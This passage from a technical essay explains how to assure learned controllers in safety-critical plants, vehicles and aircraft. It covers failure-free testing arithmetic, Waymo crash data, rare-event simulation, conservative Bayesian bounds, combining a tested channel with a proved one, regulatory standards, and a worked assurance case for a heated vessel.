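Slow systems are an exception. If a program makes one decision a day, and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target takes only about 16 months of testing. A dosing controller like the one for vancomycin is close to this case. But the method requires each decision to be an independent trial, and in a control loop the plant's state carries over from one decision to the next. Testing a whole course of treatment as one trial avoids this problem but takes longer.

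### How many miles a car needs

In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used this figure to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match human drivers. By the 3/T rule, with miles in place of hours, the answer is

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, if it were about the same as for human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

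Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would support a matching claim. That is a lower limit, because it assumes the cars never injure anyone. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety for either injuries or deaths.

Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, just short of 275 million. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. With so many crashes, chance could change the 82% by only about three percentage points in either direction.

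The human figure is less certain, because drivers don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and adjusts for them, but the reduction would still be about 74% without this adjustment. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but almost 60% of the avoided crashes, because Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate there is so high. The overall result therefore depends heavily on that estimate.

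An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the main finding. Researchers cleaned up federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers. The study still relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. The institute could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

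These results don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of what Kalra and Paddock require. Waymo does report 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which is encouraging, but a car could in principle prevent most serious injuries and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes.

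### The freeway suspension

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. Problems on freeways began to appear in 2026. SFist (2026) reported that the company took its cars off freeways in four areas in May to improve how they handle construction zones. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June for a software fix after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones.

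The problem continued after the fix. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company said no collisions or injuries had resulted.

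The crash record is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. This is consistent with the suspension, which is strong evidence that the cars had a recurring fault in one kind of situation and that the first repair was inadequate. The suspension doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because that would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly and how often people make the same mistake.

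An average over millions of miles can easily hide such a fault. If one mile in a thousand were 50 times as dangerous as the others, the overall crash rate would be only about 5% higher. Crash counts also miss a car that drives into a closure but hits nobody, so operators need to count near misses and broken rules as well.

The 3/T rule also gives the minimum amount of testing needed after a repair. Suppose a fleet used to enter a closed road once a month on average. One month without an entry is too short to show that the repair worked, because there would be a 37% chance of such a month even if the repair had done nothing. The chance of three such months in a row would be 5%, provided the cars drive as much as before and meet just as many closures. If the cars were kept off freeways during that time, the lack of entries would not be evidence that the repair worked.

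### Assumptions behind the count

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Suppose an engineer runs 30,000 simulated demands in groups of ten, and the runs in each group are so similar that they all pass or all fail. The engineer then has only 3,000 independent tests, which support a claim of $10^{-3}$ per demand instead of $10^{-4}$. A fleet has the same problem, since all the cars may run the same software and drive through the same storm. A thousand cars driving for one hour provide weaker evidence than one car driving for a thousand hours in varied conditions.

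Kalra and Paddock's argument also assumes that the system and its patterns of use stay the same, as Strigini points out in a quotation in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them up would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. The combined figure is a fair measure of the service's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about a newly released version. At 5 million miles a week, a new version would need more than a year to accumulate 275 million miles of its own.

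Strictly speaking, every update resets the count of operating experience to zero. That is too strict for a change to the passenger display, but about right for retraining a network, which can change its behaviour for any input. Engineers who want to carry over old evidence need a separate argument that the update could not have affected safety. For a small network, a verifier can sometimes prove that the old and new versions give nearly the same commands throughout the operating envelope.

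Finally, the tests must resemble actual use. Suppose an interlock passes 30,000 tests, 300 of them in severe cold. Those 300 tests show only that it fails less than 1% of the time in the cold. If a fifth of real demands come in severe cold, failures in those conditions alone could bring the overall failure probability to 0.2%, which is 20 times the intended $10^{-4}$. More tests in mild weather would not help. Engineers should choose the mix of tests from records of real demands, and run extra tests in conditions that are rare but difficult.

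### Making simulated tests go further

Most runs of a good controller are uneventful, so ordinary simulation wastes nearly all its effort. Rare-event simulation concentrates on dangerous runs and then corrects for having done so. In importance sampling, the simulator draws disturbances $x$ from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, instead of the real distribution $p$. The estimated failure probability after $N$ runs is

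$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The fraction reduces the weight of each failure by the factor by which the simulator made that disturbance more common.

Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust is more than five standard deviations above average, and gusts follow a normal distribution. This happens about once in 3.5 million flights. Estimating the probability to within 10% takes about 350 million ordinary runs. If the simulator shifts the gusts so that their average equals the crash threshold, about 570 runs give the same precision.

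The reduction in simulation runs depends on knowing how likely extreme gusts are. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the engineers assumed, crashes are about 54 times as frequent as estimated, no matter how many runs they simulate. Few people have good data on conditions that occur once in a million flights, so engineers must extrapolate. The simulator must also be accurate in extreme conditions, where engineers have had the fewest chances to check it.

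Another method, splitting, suits systems that approach danger gradually. The simulator saves the runs that come closest to failure, makes several copies of each and continues them with new random disturbances. If runs have a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of six stages on the way to failure, engineers can estimate the resulting one-in-a-million probability without millions of runs. They need a good measure of how close a run is to failure. The method may discard runs that lead to an accident without the usual warning signs.

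Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without measuring how often they happen. An algorithm, often one that uses reinforcement learning, chooses disturbances to the system. Its score rises as the system gets closer to failure and as the chosen disturbances become more likely to occur in practice. The search produces a plausible sequence of events leading to an accident, which engineers can study and prevent. Researchers first developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance.

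Such searches are useful because random runs tend to visit the same ordinary states. In the simulations by Kresse and colleagues, the car almost never reached some of the states where the proof failed. A directed search can examine those states and may show whether the danger is real. If it finds nothing, the algorithm may have searched in the wrong place, and the 3/T rule doesn't apply because the runs were not a random sample of normal use.

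### Adding a cautious prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with a limited belief about the system. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which few experts can justify. The conservative version needs only one or two statements, such as "we are 90% sure that this interlock has no design faults", and uses the worst distribution consistent with them.

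Let $\theta$ be the probability that the system is perfect, meaning that it has no design fault that could ever make it fail. If it is imperfect, it fails with some unknown probability $p$ on each demand. The worst value of $p$ is large enough to cause trouble but small enough for the system to have passed the test. The chance of passing $n$ demands and failing on the next is $p(1-p)^n$, which is largest when $p$ is about $1/n$, where it equals about $1/(en)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

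$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,n}.$$

The bound after 1,000 failure-free demands depends strongly on the prior belief:

| Prior belief that the system is perfect | Chance of failure on the next demand, at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

An observer who started with no opinion about $p$ would put the chance at about $10^{-3}$. The 90% belief makes the result about 25 times better, so an assessor should examine the grounds for that belief at least as carefully as the tests. A 90% belief may be modest for a few lines of interlock logic with a machine-checked proof, but nobody could defend it for a camera network, since such networks nearly always misread some images. An assessor could instead state a belief that the failure probability is below some small number, but could then never claim a probability lower than that number.

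### Joining a tested channel to a proved one

Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to combine testing and proof while avoiding the problem of dependent failures. Suppose a plant has two protection channels and is safe if either one works. Engineers have tested channel A, which is complicated. Channel B is so simple that they believe it is perfect, though they can't be certain.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be wrong, because both may fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby multiply a different pair of numbers:

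$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; P(\text{A fails on a demand}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect}).$$

Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is settled once engineers finish building it, so a demand that makes A more likely to fail doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The product is an upper limit on the probability that both fail, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

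If each number is $10^{-3}$, the limit is $10^{-6}$. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 3 million representative demands, but testing channel A to $10^{-3}$ takes only 3,000. Instead of protection systems, the channels could be a learned controller (A) and a simple monitor with its fallback (B), provided that the monitor can prevent harm whenever the controller issues a dangerous command.

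The first number comes from tests and has all the weaknesses of test evidence. The second is harder to justify, because no test can measure it. If B passes a million demands, that shows it rarely fails, but it could still fail on a later one. A record of earlier projects doesn't help much either, because by the $(n+1)/(n+2)$ formula, a probability of imperfection of $10^{-3}$ would require 998 earlier channels from the same process, all of them perfect.

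In practice, the probability that channel B is imperfect is a judgement about its proof. The channel is imperfect if the requirement is wrong, the verifier or compiler has a bug, or the proof assumes something false about the plant. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. Proofs have improved greatly since then, but nobody has enough data to say whether one in a thousand is wrong or one in twenty. At one in twenty, the limit is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 50 times weaker than at one in a thousand but still much better than channel A alone.

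The assessor's doubts about the two numbers may also be connected. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates the true probabilities, which nobody knows, from what an assessor can conclude about them. Suppose both channels follow the same hazard analysis, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it omits a danger present in 1% of demands. If it does, both channels will fail on those demands. This possibility adds $10^{-5}$ to the failure probability, ten times the calculated limit. Tests of channel A wouldn't reveal the problem if the testers judged the results by the same incomplete requirements.

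The formula also covers only design faults in B. If B is the single-channel steam interlock from the earlier example, its hardware fails on 0.88% of demands. Even if those failures are independent of A's, the total rises from $10^{-6}$ to about $10^{-5}$. More frequent hardware tests would then reduce the total much more than further work on the proof would.

If 10,000 identical machines each face 100 demands, a million in all, the limit of $10^{-6}$ means that the expected number of accidents is at most one. But the machines all share the same channel B, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is imperfect, in which case there could be about a thousand accidents. Otherwise, its design never causes one. An operator could reduce the risk by introducing the machines gradually and investigating every failure of channel A, because each one tests channel B.

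## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

Engineers usually have to convince someone else, such as a regulator or an independent assessor, that their evidence is sufficient. These reviewers work from published documents. A law binds everyone it covers, a standard binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, and a draft is not binding. As of December 2026, most documents about machine learning in safety-critical systems are drafts or guidance, so applicants have to combine them with older rules for hand-written software.

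### Why the older software rules fit badly

DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, relies heavily on traceability and structural coverage. Traceability links every piece of code to a requirement it implements. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. Both checks help find code that does something the requirements don't call for.

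Structural coverage measurements provide little information about a neural network's behaviour, because that behaviour depends on its weights. The main decision in a ReLU network's code is whether each ReLU is active. A single test input that makes one ReLU active and another inactive takes both branches, which can be enough for full structural coverage. In an ACAS Xu network, that test exercises only one of up to $2^{300}$ combinations of ReLU states. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the same test would probably still give 100% coverage.

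Traceability has the same weakness. Engineers can easily trace the program to the requirement "compute the network's formula", but they have no requirement to justify why one of the 13,000 weights is 0.37 and not 0.52. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, lists this among the main gaps in current certification.

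The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance", which moves scrutiny from the code to the data and training. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's view that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on operational data the network has never seen. According to He and Schumann, under EASA's early guidance applicants should record the range of conditions that guided their data collection, check the labels, give a measurable guarantee of how well the network generalises, and assess any later change, such as shrinking the network. If this evidence is incomplete, they must consider extra ways to reduce the risk, such as a monitor with a fallback.

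Applicants can answer EASA's question about unseen data directly, with a proof over the whole operating envelope, when a controller has only a few physical inputs. For a camera network, they have to rely on statistics, which may not hold when conditions change.

### Aviation

Aviation has the most detailed plans. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention. The agency published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

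The first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Guidance on controllers that fly without supervision, or that are trained by reinforcement learning, is newer and more tentative. EASA (2026) added both subjects in June 2026 to a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August.

EASA wants evidence in proportion to both the risk and how far people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool itself may need no formal approval. The agency also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The applicant has to show that the person's task is realistic, because a pilot who has two seconds to notice and correct a bad command provides little protection.

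The standard engineers would use to meet such rules is still a draft. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing it as ARP6983 / ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. By April, EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. The working group's page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The committee hopes regulators will recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, which is a method they accept for showing that an applicant meets the rules.

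The 2025 draft of the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed. A network trained to imitate an existing controller, like the one for CERN's cooling towers, would fit that description. The draft excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE's study of what they need is not due until June 2027.

The draft also covers nothing above development assurance level (DAL) C. These levels run from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for parts with no effect on safety. A learned controller that could crash an aircraft by itself would need level A, which the draft does not cover. However, ARP4754, the aviation guideline for developing whole systems, allows engineers in some cases to assign level A to one part and a level as low as C to another, if the parts are independent and a catastrophe would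 require errors in both. This might allow a learned controller at level C to be used with a monitor and fallback at level A.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), the current edition, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must themselves meet design assurance requirements, so the burden of proof moves to these simpler parts.

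The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Engineers can assure a particular version of a learned system, but for a learning system they would have to assure the learning process itself. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the agency set no dates for AI milestones. Unmanned Airspace quotes the FAA's warning that having to assure each update limits how often developers can release one.

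Research for US aviation has gone beyond level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses "Overarching Properties", which replace detailed rules about code with three broader claims: the specified behaviour is what people want, the system behaves as specified, and anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last claim is hard to support for a neural network because nobody can identify which weights are "extra". The report is a worked study and doesn't mean that a regulator has approved such a system.

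### Process plants and nuclear sites

IEC 61511 does not cover neural networks in safety functions, but it does not rule out a learned controller in the separate, ordinary control system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques and does not recommend it for SIL 2 or above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives engineers a more detailed way to sort cases. It offers guidance and sets no requirements. Engineers first ask how the system uses AI:

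| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions in a safety function | A network decides when to close the steam valve |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but makes no decisions | A network looks for signs of a failing sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A network helps choose test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller makes trips more frequent |
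| D | Outside and separated so that it can't affect it | A network forecasts next month's steam costs |

Technology is classified by whether known methods can establish the necessary properties. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology can't meet them fully, but engineers can identify additional methods that establish the remaining properties. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A small network with a proof over its whole input range is a plausible candidate for Class II. A large language model that chooses valve positions would be very hard to place anywhere but Class III.

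Fink and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 5469 is one of several recent documents that recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance in ISO/IEC 5469 into requirements and was still in draft in 2025.

In September 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI that tie the amount of scrutiny to the consequences of a failure and to how autonomously the AI can act. The principles are advice to developers and do not approve any design. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They advise operators to keep a way of running the plant without the AI, and they firmly oppose letting large language models make safety decisions.

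### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends existing car safety standards to components that use AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that reached its third edition in 2023, requires the manufacturer to argue that the vehicle is safe and to address a long list of hazards and common mistakes. It sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark. This flexibility suits a new technology, but the result depends heavily on how competent and independent the assessor is.

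The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, so a learned controller may qualify even if a separate trip performs the safety function. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness and doesn't require mathematical proof.

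The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to aircraft and cars through the rules for each sector, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal partly for that purpose. The Act's original text applied the duties from August 2026 to safety components in infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, and from August 2027 to those in products that already need outside certification. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers can find the deadlines in force in the current consolidated text, which may differ from the 2024 version.

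### Should learning enter the safety function?

Many safety engineers want to keep learned components out of the safety function. They can analyse a simple trip completely and estimate how often its hardware fails, but they have no comparable way to estimate a network's failure probability. A network is also most likely to err in unusual conditions, which is often when the plant needs protection. If a thermometer and a spring-loaded valve can prevent the accident, adding a network increases risk for no benefit.

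Others, including the draft ARP6983 / ED-324, would allow learned components at low safety levels, with additional measures. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the European proposal also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A failure there does limited damage, and engineers gain experience they can't get in a laboratory. EASA adds that some AI systems bring safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. Automatic braking for pedestrians is an example, because a simple switch can't detect someone stepping into the road.

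Whether to keep a neural network out of the safety function should depend mainly on whether a simple measurement can reveal the danger in time. The case for keeping it out is very strong when such a measurement exists, as with an overheating vessel. Otherwise, excluding the network may leave people with no protection at all. But success at a low safety level is weak evidence for a higher one, because by the 3/T rule, showing a failure rate 10,000 times lower takes 10,000 times as many hours of failure-free operation.

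### An assurance case for a heated vessel

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers break the top claim into smaller claims until test results, calculations or records can support each one directly. UK regulators of nuclear plants and military aircraft already use such cases.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) built a safety argument for a neural network behind a safety filter, to meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. Those criteria normally assume that engineers can verify the controller itself. In the two chapters of criteria they examined, they found two criteria that a complex network could hardly meet through direct verification, so they argued from the filter's properties instead. This argument needs less evidence about the network but much more about the filter. For the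 barrier functions alone, they asked for an approved statement of the limits, a table of the largest disturbances, measured delays, an independently reviewed derivation, and simulations of extreme cases. They acknowledged that the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent.

The same approach works for the steam-heated vessel that becomes dangerous above 160°C. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the steam valve, and at 142°C a monitor hands control to a fallback, which closes that valve. With delays of up to 8 seconds for the sensor, 1 for the monitor and 4 for the valve, the temperature rises by at most another 6.5°C, to 148.5°C. If the fallback fails, an independent trip at 150°C closes a second valve. The top claim is that the vessel exceeds 160°C less than once in 1,000 years.

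| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trip works in time for any command | Full steam adds at most 6°C before the second valve closes | Heating test at full steam; timed tests of the sensor and valve |
| The trip fails on fewer than 1% of demands | Known failure rates and a yearly test | Failure records, test procedure and results |
| The controller can't disable the trip | Separate sensor, logic and valve | Wiring drawings; tests with the controller switched off and sending false values |
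| The trip is needed at most once in 10 years | The controller passes 142°C ten times a year, and the fallback fails once in 100 times | Operating logs; proof of the monitor's code; tests with deliberate faults |
| These claims stay true | Nobody changes weights, settings or equipment without a review | Fingerprint of the weights, change records, log of every trip |

No row includes a claim that the network chooses good temperatures. The network's behaviour affects only the fourth row, through how often it triggers the fallback. The case also covers only overheating from steam, so it would still hold if the network spoiled every batch at 90°C.

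### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should assess the possible harm before examining the network. EASA similarly suggests that authorities first ask what the system is for, where it may operate and what it should not be used for. If the worst possible command can kill someone and nothing blocks it, the applicant has to show that the network will never issue it, and the review becomes far more demanding.

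| Question | A good answer | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What must never happen, and under which conditions do you claim that it won't? | Hazards from people who know the plant, with limits and ranges that operators can measure | "The system is safe in normal operation" |
| 2. What if the network issues the worst command at the worst moment? | A calculation that includes every delay and ends in a safe state | Reasons why the network wouldn't do that |
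| 3. What exactly did you prove? | The property, input range, plant model, tool version and fingerprint of the weights | "Formally verified", with no property named |
| 4. Which assumptions could turn out false, and who would notice? | A measured value, a margin and a regular check for each one | Perfect sensors assumed in a footnote |
| 5. What do the controller, fallback and trip share? | A list of shared sensors, power, software, settings and staff, with the effect of losing each | Failure probabilities multiplied without such a list |
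| 6. How often will the protection have to act? | A rate from this controller's own logs, and an alarm if it rises | A rate copied from the previous controller |
| 7. What do the tests support? | The number of independent trials, their conditions, the software version and every failure | A large total of hours or miles from many versions |
| 8. What happens after an update? | Named changes that require new proofs or tests before use | Retraining that goes live automatically |
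| 9. What would make you switch it off? | Limits written down in advance, and a person with the authority to act | Nobody can name a limit |

Good answers contain facts that the reviewer can check. For the second question, a reviewer of the vessel could ask to see the trip close the other valve while the steam valve is held fully open. For the fifth, the reviewer could disconnect the controller's power supply and see whether the trip still works. An applicant who objects that such tests might damage the plant may not be confident that the trip will work.

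Asking the sixth question reveals a mistake in the vessel's case. The table's figure of one accident in about 1,180 years meets the target, but it assumes that the fallback fails only once in 100 times. If the monitor and fallback run on the ordinary control system, IEC 61511 requires the claimed risk reduction to be less than 10. The trip then has to act at least once a year, and the expected interval between accidents falls to about 155 years.

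The applicant could run the monitor and fallback on separate hardware and build them to the safety standard, or add a second trip channel of a different type. Retraining the controller to stay further below 142°C would also help, but the applicant would then need new logs to show that it does.
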